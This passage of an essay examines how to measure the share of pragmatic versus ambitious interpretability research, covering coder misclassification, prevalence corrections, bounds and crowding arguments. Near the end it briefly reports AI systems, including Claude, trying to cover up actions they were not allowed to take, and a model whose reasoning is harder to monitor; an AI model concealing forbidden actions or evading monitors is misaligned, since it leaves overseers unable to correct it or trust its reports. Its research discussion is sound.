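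| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers from ten conferences | Exactly one class | A language model |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 papers on ethics or safety | Up to three categories | One author |

In the shallow review, the number of outputs per person varies too much between categories to convert a count of papers into a count of people at a single rate. Sparse coding has 44 outputs for about 75 FTEs, roughly six for every ten people. Pragmatic interpretability has three for about 45, less than one for every ten. Human inductive biases has six outputs for four people. Some of this variation comes from how the reviewers collected links, but some is probably real, since some projects, like the Sonnet 4.5 audit, produce no separate paper.

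Estimates of SAE research's share of interpretability vary widely. Sparse coding accounts for 11% of the review's interpretability FTEs and 22% of its interpretability outputs. The nearest category in the conference survey accounts for 31% of the papers, but it includes other concept-based methods, and the survey's papers come from different years and were written for different readers. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributes to the gap between 11% and 31%.

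The surveys also differ in how many labels they allow per paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues can count a paper that uses an SAE to trace a circuit as both concept-based and mechanistic, but Silva and Oduro have to put it in one class. The first study's two totals are not enough to predict the second study's counts, because those depend on which papers received both labels.

Nearly all of the 617 explainability papers should also be among the 69,290, because the larger study covers the same conferences and years. Recoding these papers under both schemes and comparing the labels would show how many mechanistic papers Silva and Oduro classify as safety, how many as reliability and how many as general machine learning. It would not show how many are ambitious or pragmatic, because neither scheme classifies papers by their authors' ultimate goals.

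## How coding errors move a measured share

A survey that sorted papers by their authors' goals would still misclassify some. The effect on the measured share depends less on the number of errors than on whether errors in one direction outnumber those in the other. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their formulas apply here too.

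Suppose for now that every project has one correct label, either "pragmatic" or "other". Let p be the true pragmatic share and q the share that a coder reports. The coder's sensitivity, Se, is the fraction of "pragmatic" projects they label correctly, and their specificity, Sp, is the fraction of "other" projects they label correctly.

The projects that end up with the label "pragmatic" come from two places. Some really are pragmatic, and these make up Se × p of the field. The rest are false positives. Other work makes up 1 − p of the field, and the coder wrongly calls a fraction 1 − Sp of it pragmatic. Adding the two gives

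q = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The table applies this to three invented coders and an invented field of 100 projects, 30 of which are pragmatic.

| Coder | Se | Sp | Pragmatic projects found | Other projects wrongly added | Reported share | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.95 | 0.75 | 28.5 | 17.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Strict | 0.60 | 0.97 | 18 | 2.1 | 20% | 86% |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.85 | 19.5 | 10.5 | 30% | 79% |

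The balanced coder gets the most labels wrong but reports exactly the right share, because this coder misses 10.5 pragmatic projects and wrongly counts 10.5 others as pragmatic. Hopkins and King (2010), in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, warned that a method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still be hugely biased about the share in each category. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022), in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science*, write that the bias can even grow as the percentage of correct labels rises. Replacing the balanced coder with the strict one would increase both. So a study that reports only its coders' accuracy gives readers little idea of how wrong its total might be.

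### Random and one-sided mistakes

Random mistakes in a yes-or-no label usually pull the measured share towards 50% instead of cancelling out, because the larger class has more projects to mislabel. If a coder gets 10% of the labels wrong at random in the invented field, 3 of the 30 pragmatic projects leave the class and 7 of the 70 others enter it, so the coder reports a share of 34% instead of 30%.

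The distortion is worse for a rare class. If the true share were 7%, the same error rates would produce a figure of about 16%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds that false positives also dominate the error when language models label content for rare violations of a platform's rules. Specificity therefore matters more than sensitivity when pragmatic work is defined narrowly.

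One-sided mistakes come from a rule or belief that the coder applies consistently. A coder who thinks every paper about probes is pragmatic will label some ambitious projects as pragmatic but rarely make the opposite mistake. Such mistakes can move a share in either direction, and by much more than careless ones would.

A larger sample doesn't correct either kind of error. If the generous coder labels a random sample of 100 projects from a very large field, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 56%. With 10,000 projects, it narrows to 45% to 47%. The true share is still 30%, so the larger sample only makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

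Coding the same projects again helps with random mistakes. If three coders each mislabel 10% of the projects independently and the majority decides, the reported share falls from 34% to about 31%. But a majority vote won't help if all three coders believe that probe papers are pragmatic, or if they are three runs of one language model.

### Correcting the total

If researchers know a coder's error rates, they can work backwards from the reported share to the true one. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. It is the formula above, solved for p:

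p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the measured share minus the share of projects the coder would label "pragmatic" if none were. The denominator is the probability that a pragmatic project gets that label minus the probability that any other project does. For the generous coder, the corrected share is (0.46 − 0.25) / 0.70 = 0.30, which matches the true share.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains when this correction fails. If the denominator is zero, the label is equally likely for both kinds of project and gives no information about the true share. The correction can also give an impossible result. A coder with a specificity of 0.75 should label at least 25% of projects pragmatic, even if none are. If that coder reports 20%, the corrected share is −7%, so the assumed error rates can't be right for those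 projects.

Their worked example shows how much the corrected estimate depends on the error rates. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had compared the rapid test with a more reliable one and found that it detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a negative result for 31 of 32 people without HIV. With these rates, the corrected estimate is 2.4%. If all 32 had tested negative, it would have been 5.7%.

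The standard error of the 2.4% is 3.7 percentage points, and most of it comes from having checked only 32 uninfected people. By the same formula, surveying a million participants would reduce the error only to about 3.3 points. A count of interpretability research would have a similar problem. Suppose researchers estimated the generous coder's error rates from 100 projects with known labels, 30 pragmatic and 70 other. Even if the coder then labelled every project in a large field, the corrected share would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points.

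*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a language model's judgments. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with reference answers, its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity 0.97, and the study used these rates to correct the model's totals across 65,704 pairs. The correction assumes that both rates are the same throughout the full set.

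That assumption is risky when items count for different amounts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* notes that widely seen posts may be harder to label than obscure ones. In interpretability, large projects may be harder to classify, since work such as circuit tracing can serve several aims. For example, a field might have 90 one-person projects and 10 nine-person projects, with 30% of each group pragmatic. Suppose a coder labels every small project correctly but calls all ten large ones pragmatic. By projects, the coder reports a pragmatic share of 37%, and the correction brings this back to 30%. By people, the coder reports 65%, and a correction using the error rates for projects lowers it only to 61%.

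### When nobody has the right answers

An epidemiologist can check a rapid test against a better one, but there is no better test for a label whose definition is in dispute. The invented coders A and B called 30 and 55 of the same 100 projects pragmatic, and both chose 25 of them. If A's labels are the reference, B has a sensitivity of 25/30, or 0.83, and a specificity of 40/70, or 0.57, and the correction turns B's 55% into 30%. If B's labels are the reference, A has a sensitivity of 0.45 and a specificity of 0.89, and the correction turns A's 30% into 55%. Both calculations are correct, but they only convert one coder's total into the other's.

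Reporting a range is an alternative that needs no reference. A and B agree that 25 projects are pragmatic and that 40 are not, and they dispute the other 35. The pragmatic share is between 25%, if none of the disputed projects count, and 60%, if they all do. Horowitz and Manski argue more generally in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* that when data contain errors, estimating bounds is more natural than seeking a single value the data can't determine.

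This range covers every coder who accepts the labels that A and B share, however that coder would settle the rest. A claim that the pragmatic share is above some level holds for all of these coders only if the clear cases alone exceed that level. "More than 20% of projects are pragmatic" holds for all of them. "More than 28%" doesn't, although A and B would both agree with it, because a stricter coder could accept only the 25 clear cases. A claim that the share is below some level holds for all of them only if the clear and disputed cases together are below it, so "less than half" fails as well.

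Two coders are unlikely to represent everyone's views, so the next table shows invented results for a panel of twelve, like the panel in the test proposed earlier.

| Coders who chose "pragmatic" | Projects |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 18 |
| 10 or 11 | 9 |
| 3 to 9 | 28 |
| 1 or 2 | 13 |
| None | 32 |

The range is 18% to 68% if one dissenter is enough to make a project disputed, and 27% to 55% if it takes at least three. The first rule lets one careless coder widen the range, and the second could exclude the dissent of a small group with a reasonable definition, so it's best to publish the whole table.

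Stronger assumptions about the coders can narrow the ranges. Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, object to the common practice of improving agreement until it passes some threshold and then ignoring the remaining disagreements. They argue that this is unsafe at any level of agreement short of near-perfect. Their own method assumes that each coder is equally accurate in every category, and that when two coders disagree, one of them is right.

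Grimmer and colleagues applied the method to 121 news stories that two coders had classified with 88% agreement. The coders found almost the same share of stories about inequality, 12% and 11%. The method still gave a range of 7% to 12% for that share, and 0% to 19% after allowing for the small number of stories. They say the range is useful even if there is no true answer. In that case, each coder has a personal model of the categories, and the range shows the shares that different mixtures of the two models would produce.

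However, the method can't reconcile A's 30% with B's 55%. A coder who is better than chance and equally accurate in both classes reports a share that is too close to 50%, so the true share would have to be at most 30% by A's count and at least 55% by B's. Coders from opposing camps are likely to lean toward different classes, which makes their accuracy vary by class. When Grimmer and colleagues simulated coders with this kind of varying accuracy, their range contained the true share only 65% of the time. The wider range of clear and disputed cases is therefore safer here.

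*Partially identified prevalence estimation under misclassification using the Kappa coefficient* (Kunz, Augustin and Küchenhoff, 2010) derives a range for the true share from the kappa of two codings when the error rates are unknown. The method requires the two codings to be independent, but coders who learned the same definition from the same posts may well make the same mistakes.

### Trends

Counts are often better at showing a change than a level. The formula can be rearranged as

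q = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p

If the coder's error rates stay the same from year to year, the first term doesn't change, so the measured change is the true change multiplied by Se + Sp − 1. The table shows an invented field in which the pragmatic share grows from 30% to 40%.

| | First year | Second year | Change in points | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 30% | 40% | 10 | 33% |
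| Generous coder | 46% | 53% | 7 | 15% |
| Strict coder | 20% | 26% | 6 | 28% |

The two coders report very different shares, but both find growth. A coder's measured trend has the right direction as long as sensitivity plus specificity (Se + Sp) is greater than 1, meaning that the coder does better than chance. The measured size of the trend is unreliable, especially in claims such as "pragmatic work grew by 15%", because false positives inflate the starting figure.

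All of this assumes that error rates stay fixed. Suppose the true share stays at 30%, but the coders' sensitivity rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and their specificity falls from 0.97 to 0.85. The reported share would more than double, from 17% to 38%. If the true share had fallen from 30% to 20%, the reported share would still have risen from 17% to 30%.

The measured share of pragmatic work can rise even if coders keep the same rules, because they will recognize more of it if authors start to state pragmatic aims more openly.

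Correcting each year's total with the same error rates can make comparisons between years less accurate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied language models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge's Se + Sp − 1 was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. Using a single set of error rates for both models confidently ranked the less accurate one higher. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough difference in the judge's performance on the two models made the corrected comparison less accurate than the uncorrected one. The same could happen when comparing interpretability papers from two years or two labs, so researchers would need to check the coders' error rates separately for each.

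Where there are no true answers to check against, the range of coders' estimates for each year is a poor test of a trend. If the range moved from 25–60% to 35–70%, the two ranges would overlap, but a coder would find a fall only by being generous in the first year and strict in the second. A more informative test is to have every coder label both years' projects in mixed order and then compare each coder's two totals. If all of them find growth, the trend doesn't depend on whose definition is right.

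### Coding compared with other uncertainties

In the shallow review, changing the definition moved the pragmatic share by 44 points. If the errors in the FTE ranges were independent, their uncertainty typically moved the share by only 3 to 7 points either way.

Work that nobody outside the AI companies has seen is harder to assess. Arb Research says its figures are off by an unknown factor because it used only public information. It also says that its review mostly captures work on problems that people can already write papers about, and that leaving out a researcher or paper is not strong evidence that they don't matter.

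Unseen work affects a share the same way disputed work does, because all of it could belong to either class. If a fifth of all interpretability work were unseen, a pragmatic share of 30% in the seen work could correspond to a true share anywhere from 24% to 44%. Unseen work would have to make up 44% of the field, or about 520 FTEs on top of the 659 in the shallow review, to create as much uncertainty as the choice of definition does in that review. That much unseen work seems unlikely, though outsiders can't rule it out.

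Hidden work is probably not a random sample of the field, because companies have commercial reasons to keep the details of their monitors private. If most of it is monitoring work, public counts understate the pragmatic share, or the applied share if the codebook separates applied from pragmatic work.

These uncertainties also add up. A and B's clear and disputed cases give a range of 25–60%, which widens to 20–68% if a fifth of the field is unseen. Companies could narrow the range by reporting how many people they employ on each kind of work, but they would first have to decide what counts as pragmatic.

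## Which conclusions about balance depend on the count

People usually want to know the pragmatic share of interpretability research so they can decide what the next researcher should work on or what the next grant should fund. Some of these decisions require an accurate count, which the field doesn't have, but others can be made without any count.

### The crowding argument

The best-known recommendation that seems to rest on a count is that more researchers should turn pragmatic. One argument for it has three steps:

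1. Most interpretability work is not pragmatic.
2. An extra researcher adds less where many people already work.
3. So the next researcher should do pragmatic work.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* contains the parts of this argument but doesn't set them out this way. It calls work on proxy tasks for AGI safety the most "neglected and tractable" part of interpretability. It also says the field is likely to have too much curiosity-driven basic science relative to its value, because many researchers find such work the most appealing.

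The only evidence offered for step 1 is the DeepMind team's impression that most of the field favours this basic science. The team calls the objection that ambitious reverse-engineering may not be overcrowded "fair", and says it is "pretty hard to tell".

Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers do curiosity-driven science, 30 do pragmatic work and 10 are trying to understand a whole network. Step 1 is still true, but the crowding argument now favours sending the next person to join the 10. In Arb Research's review, reverse engineering has 23% of the estimated FTEs and pragmatic work has from 7% to 51%, so which of the two looks more crowded can depend on how a coder defines pragmatic work.

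Basic science could be 20% of the field and still be too much relative to its value, or 80% and still be too little, so "too much" doesn't mean "most". A count can show basic science's share of the field, but deciding whether that share is too large also requires judging its value.

The first step can also go out of date. In December 2025, the team looked forward to a time when it would no longer consider its approach neglected. Since then, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction.

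### How quickly extra researchers stop adding

Step 2 is often true, because the first person to study a problem makes the easiest discoveries and later researchers have to look harder. But the advice depends on how quickly the returns fall.

Suppose everyone does either ambitious or pragmatic work, and the output of each kind grows with the square root of the number of people, so that four times as many people achieve twice as much. Let s be the pragmatic share. Let r be how much pragmatic work would achieve, compared with ambitious work, if both had the same number of people. The next researcher then adds more by doing pragmatic work if

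r > √(s / (1 − s))

If returns fall faster, so that each doubling of the workforce adds only a fixed amount, the condition no longer includes a square root. The table uses the three shares found by applying different rules for mixed projects to the same invented field of ten.

| Pragmatic share | r needed, square-root returns | r needed, faster-falling returns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
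| 45% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 1.53 | 2.33 |

With square-root returns, someone who thinks pragmatic work is twice as productive as ambitious work should recommend it whichever rule the coder used, and someone who thinks it is a third as productive should never recommend it. The count changes the advice only for people whose estimate of r lies between 0.5 and 1.53. That range probably includes many thoughtful people, and it gets wider if returns fall faster. If extra researchers always added the same amount, the count would not affect the advice at all.

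One objection to the argument is that breakthroughs are rare and large. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises it in an appendix and concedes that basic science may have "heavier tails", meaning that a few exceptional results account for much of its value. Gao relies on a similar idea in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, where he says the point of research is to make "big bets with big payoffs".

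Crowding matters less when each researcher has only a small chance of a breakthrough. If each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making some discovery, the first adds 0.1 percentage points to the field's chance of making it and the fifty-first still adds 0.095, so the presence of fifty others is a poor reason to stay away. If the chance is 1 in 20, the first adds 5 points and the fifty-first adds less than 0.4. This assumes that people try different things. If all fifty share a mistaken assumption, another person who shares it adds almost nothing.

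Nick Cammarata's reinterpretation of the cat-and-car neuron illustrates both points. In the passages that Zvi quotes, Cammarata says he had looked at the pictures behind the neuron hundreds of times before he spent the few seconds it took to see the V shape. The example was much studied, but nobody had made this easy discovery because the accepted explanation seemed good enough.

The size of this discovery is much less clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI suggested that the day it was published might be among the most important in the history of deep learning. Zvi thinks it is an important update that some people greatly oversold. A funder can hardly estimate the size of a breakthrough reliably in advance if experts can't agree on it afterward.

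In response to the objection, the DeepMind team agrees that some fraction of the field should follow its curiosity. But it thinks the hard part is working out which ideas are great, and that many researchers persist too long with unproductive ones. The team doesn't say how large the fraction should be, so we can't tell from a count whether the field has reached it.

A different objection is that a line of research may need a minimum size. Researchers depend on colleagues to check their results, maintain shared tools and train newcomers, and a group too small to do these things may achieve very little. Until the group reaches that size, each extra person could add more than the last.

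A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* comes close to this view, calling pragmatic interpretability "great" but not wanting the field to abandon ambitious work entirely. Another commenter proposes a new lab that would fully understand one-layer models, then two-layer models, then four-layer models. This programme would be much less valuable if everyone left after the first stage.

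Cammarata gives another reason why returns might rise. He compares interpreting a network to solving a jigsaw puzzle, because each piece of understanding constrains the rest. Explaining the whole network may therefore be easier than explaining only the parts that interest you most. If he is right, ambitious work becomes more productive as more people, or more AI systems, join in. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what the field needs, but he labels that idea "highly speculative".

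Neither he nor the commenters say how many people would be enough. Without an estimate, the minimum-size objection can justify continuing an ambitious programme but can't show that the present one is too small.

### Crowded problems and crowded classes

Even if returns fall steadily, the next researcher shouldn't necessarily go where few people are. An area may be empty because it is unpromising or because nobody has the skills for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells readers to consider their comparative advantage, and to do something other than interpretability if a project doesn't suit the field's strengths.

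The most serious problem with step 3 is that researchers cluster on particular problems, and "ambitious" and "pragmatic" are far too broad to show which ones. The DeepMind team's own advice about neglected work is much more specific. The team says that a researcher can now have a large impact much more easily by interpreting reasoning models than by studying SAEs, and warns that once a finding such as emergent misalignment goes viral, many other people will have the same idea for a follow-up.

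A newcomer who chose emergent misalignment because the pragmatic class looked small could end up in one of the busiest parts of AI safety. Checking who else works on the problem would take an afternoon and be more useful than knowing what share of the whole field is pragmatic.

After listing changes in AI and disappointments in the field, the team says the strongest argument for its approach is that it "seems impactful". Unlike the argument from crowding, this doesn't depend on the count. If steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped Anthropic audit the model, it would have helped just as much in a field where 90% of researchers were pragmatic.

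An argument for changing the balance needs to compare the two kinds of work, because time a researcher spends on one can't be spent on the other. The team offers some evidence for such a comparison. Researchers had put enormous effort into SAEs, partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions for concepts, but the best method for suppressing Sonnet's awareness of being tested was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. This is a good reason to try simple methods first, but weaker evidence that the next pragmatic project will beat the next ambitious one, since the team picked the case as an unusually clear demonstration of its principles. The team says its real reason for believing in those principles is its experience of many projects, which outsiders can't easily assess.

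### What the other parties want more of

Several people who seem to oppose the DeepMind team are talking about a different division, and sometimes about a different field.

Gao argues that ambitious work is making progress and should continue, but he doesn't say what share of researchers should do it. Even the commenter who called full understanding unattainable wants most of the ambitious agendas in the portfolio. Another commenter is glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are taking complementary approaches, as long as both keep publishing. These views are all compatible with the DeepMind team's description of reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

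Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made a broader complaint in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that asking about impact, comparative advantage and payoffs within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, he wrote, especially before they had worked out the theories. He saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in safety researchers' retreat from the fundamental problem, though a much more principled one than his other examples.

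After Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected, Ngo distinguished three kinds of safety work: work that mainly serves to persuade politicians and AI company leaders, engineering that tries to make models better aligned, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wants more of the science. In his view, ambitious interpretability was an attempt at science, while pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering and may turn out to be mostly persuasion.

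Ngo's claim about balance concerns AI safety as a whole. He first wrote that it sometimes felt as if "almost the entire field" was concentrating on persuasive memos for politicians, then changed this to "most of the field". He gave no figures for either version. He also named mechanistic interpretability as one of roughly two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him, so he could want more people in it without contradicting that claim.

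Ngo and Shah argued about whose view was more common among readers, but Ngo thought the question wasn't worth much of their time, and Shah decided it wasn't his real objection. They still disagreed about whether incremental work can be relied on to reduce risk, which a survey of how researchers spend their time wouldn't settle. Shah thinks nearly all progress in the world comes from incremental work.

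Moshkovitz and colleagues want explainability research to put foundations before ad-hoc methods. Of the 617 conference papers they surveyed, 77% propose a new method and only 11% formally define what an explanation is supposed to achieve. They mainly criticize methods that claim to help people use or oversee AI, and say their criticism is not primarily about research on model internals aimed at scientific understanding.

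Their division doesn't match either of the other two. They want researchers to test explanations on specific tasks such as debugging and auditing, which the DeepMind team would welcome. They also warn that neglecting long-term foundations for quick empirical results can be short-sighted, which sounds more like Gao. A new SAE design that only reduces reconstruction error could count as ambitious in a survey of aims but as an ad-hoc method under their division.

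| Who | Field they discuss | How they divide it | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind team | Interpretability | Pragmatic work and the rest | More pragmatism from the next researchers |
| Gao and commenters | Interpretability | Attempts at full understanding and the rest | Ambitious work to continue |
| Ngo | AI safety | Science, engineering and persuasion | More science |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Explainability in machine learning | Foundations and new methods | Priority for foundations |

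A single career change could satisfy everyone in the table. Someone who makes alarming demonstrations for politicians could move to an interpretability team, work out what would count as a correct explanation of why a model deceives people, and test that definition on models with planted goals. The field would gain some science, some work on foundations and a proxy task without taking anyone away from ambitious interpretability.

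The two camps compete when a talented researcher has to choose between a circuit project and a monitoring project. The commenter who doesn't want the field to abandon ambitious work entirely guesses that opponents mostly doubt whether its existing agendas are promising enough. That disagreement is about what the research would yield, and it could continue even if both sides agreed on the count.

### Sorting the common conclusions

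| Conclusion | Dependence on coding | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Most of the field does X" | High, unless the share is far from half | Clear cases of X that exceed half by themselves |
| "The ratio of X to Y is 3 to 1" | High | An agreed rule for mixed work, and error rates for both classes |
| "The field has moved towards X" | High if labels drifted | The same coders labelling both years' work in mixed order |
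| "At least N people do X" | Low if there are N clear cases | A list of those people and their projects |
| "The next grant should go to X" | Usually low | Evidence about what the grant would achieve |

A claim about a majority can hold despite many classification errors if the majority is large. When Moshkovitz and colleagues spot-checked their survey, people disagreed with the language model on 12% of answers. Even if the model had wrongly added that many papers to the group proposing new methods, and left none out, 65% of papers would still belong there. With an error rate of 30%, about the worst that so small a check allows, the share would be only 47%. The claim that most explainability papers propose new methods is therefore fairly safe, but the claim that most interpretability work is pragmatic is not, because the pragmatic share can be above or below half under different reasonable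 definitions.

Ratios change even more than shares when mixed projects are classified differently. In the earlier invented field of ten projects, the ratio of ambitious to pragmatic work is 4 to 1 if the mixed projects all count as ambitious and 3 to 7 if they all count as pragmatic, a more than ninefold change.

Counts that use broader categories have the same problem. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from four training programmes, including MATS, and annotated each with research themes to see what the field is betting on as it trains new researchers. But a theme such as mechanistic interpretability can include both a search for circuits and a test of features as a safety tool, so its size doesn't show how many trainees are learning to do ambitious work.

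Claims about movement are safest when they describe particular work that started or stopped, such as "DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research in 2025," because they don't depend on how research is classified. A claim like "Interpretability became more pragmatic in 2025" requires a codebook that defines "pragmatic" the same way for 2025 and the year it is compared with.

Claims of the form "at least N" are underrated, because they can survive disputes over individual cases. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* reports that "tens of millions of dollars" went into interpretability after the early success with features. A coder could dispute many of the grants without making that false. Answering the minimum-size objection also takes only this kind of claim. If ambitious work required 20 full-time researchers, a list of 25 whose work everyone accepts as ambitious would be enough, whatever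 the other few hundred people in the field were doing.

The advice about the next grant depends least on how research is classified, because a funder chooses between actual proposals. The funder can ask what each would achieve, who else is working on the same problem, and whether the applicants would do the work without the money. If the answers are close, a funder might reasonably prefer the approach with less support. A wrong count is most likely to change the decision in these close cases, so the funder should at least check that they would still prefer the same approach if the categories were defined differently.

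### Two statements from 2026

The argument in Anthropic's December 2026 announcement uses almost no evidence about the field's balance, although the announcement can itself look like such evidence. Lindsey gives reasons why interpretability is now more useful for immediate safety work. One is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need explaining, including by trying to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Explaining such behavior often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less, for which he also cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

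These arguments are about expected returns, so they belong in the last row of the table. A reader could object, for instance, that better monitors would need the fuller understanding that the team has made less of a priority. Showing that the field was already 40% pragmatic, or only 10%, would not refute these arguments.

Others may cite the announcement as evidence that the field has moved towards pragmatic work, but that conclusion depends on how the new work is coded. A strict coder might class an investigation of a real incident involving Claude as applied rather than pragmatic, because it has a present-day use. It is safer to conclude that a leading team has moved away from its long-term attempt to break whole models down into interpretable parts, because Lindsey says so directly and the new work doesn't need to be classified.

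The claim in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) is much harder to separate from how research is classified. Braun, an AI safety researcher, wishes the median safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and says that job and funding incentives are biased against ambition. Braun uses "ambitious" to describe the size of a problem in any part of AI safety, so a bold attempt to monitor every model inside a company might qualify even though it wouldn't explain how any network works.

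A claim about the median safety researcher is a claim about a majority, since at least half of safety researchers choose problems no more ambitious than the median researcher's. To check it, someone would have to rank the problems by ambition. Braun ran into this difficulty when he planned to list ambitious projects that had not paid off, to celebrate the people behind them. He soon felt uncomfortable including some work and excluding other work without a more thorough analysis, which he didn't think was worth the effort.

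His claim about incentives is easier to test. One could pair researchers with similar records, where one in each pair had chosen a problem that nearly everyone considers ambitious, and compare their later jobs and grants. This would require some clear cases of ambitious research, but no estimate of how common it is.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that without examples he found it hard to know what he thought of Braun's view. He was glad the Alignment Research Center had pursued its ambitious work. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people who worked on it could have done something else. The number of those people affects the size of the loss, but whether there was a loss depends on what they achieved and what they would otherwise have done. He wished they had either adopted the pragmatic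 attitude earlier or been much more careful in their claims about progress towards ambitious goals. The first change would have shown up in a portfolio count, but the second could have improved the research without changing how anyone was classified.
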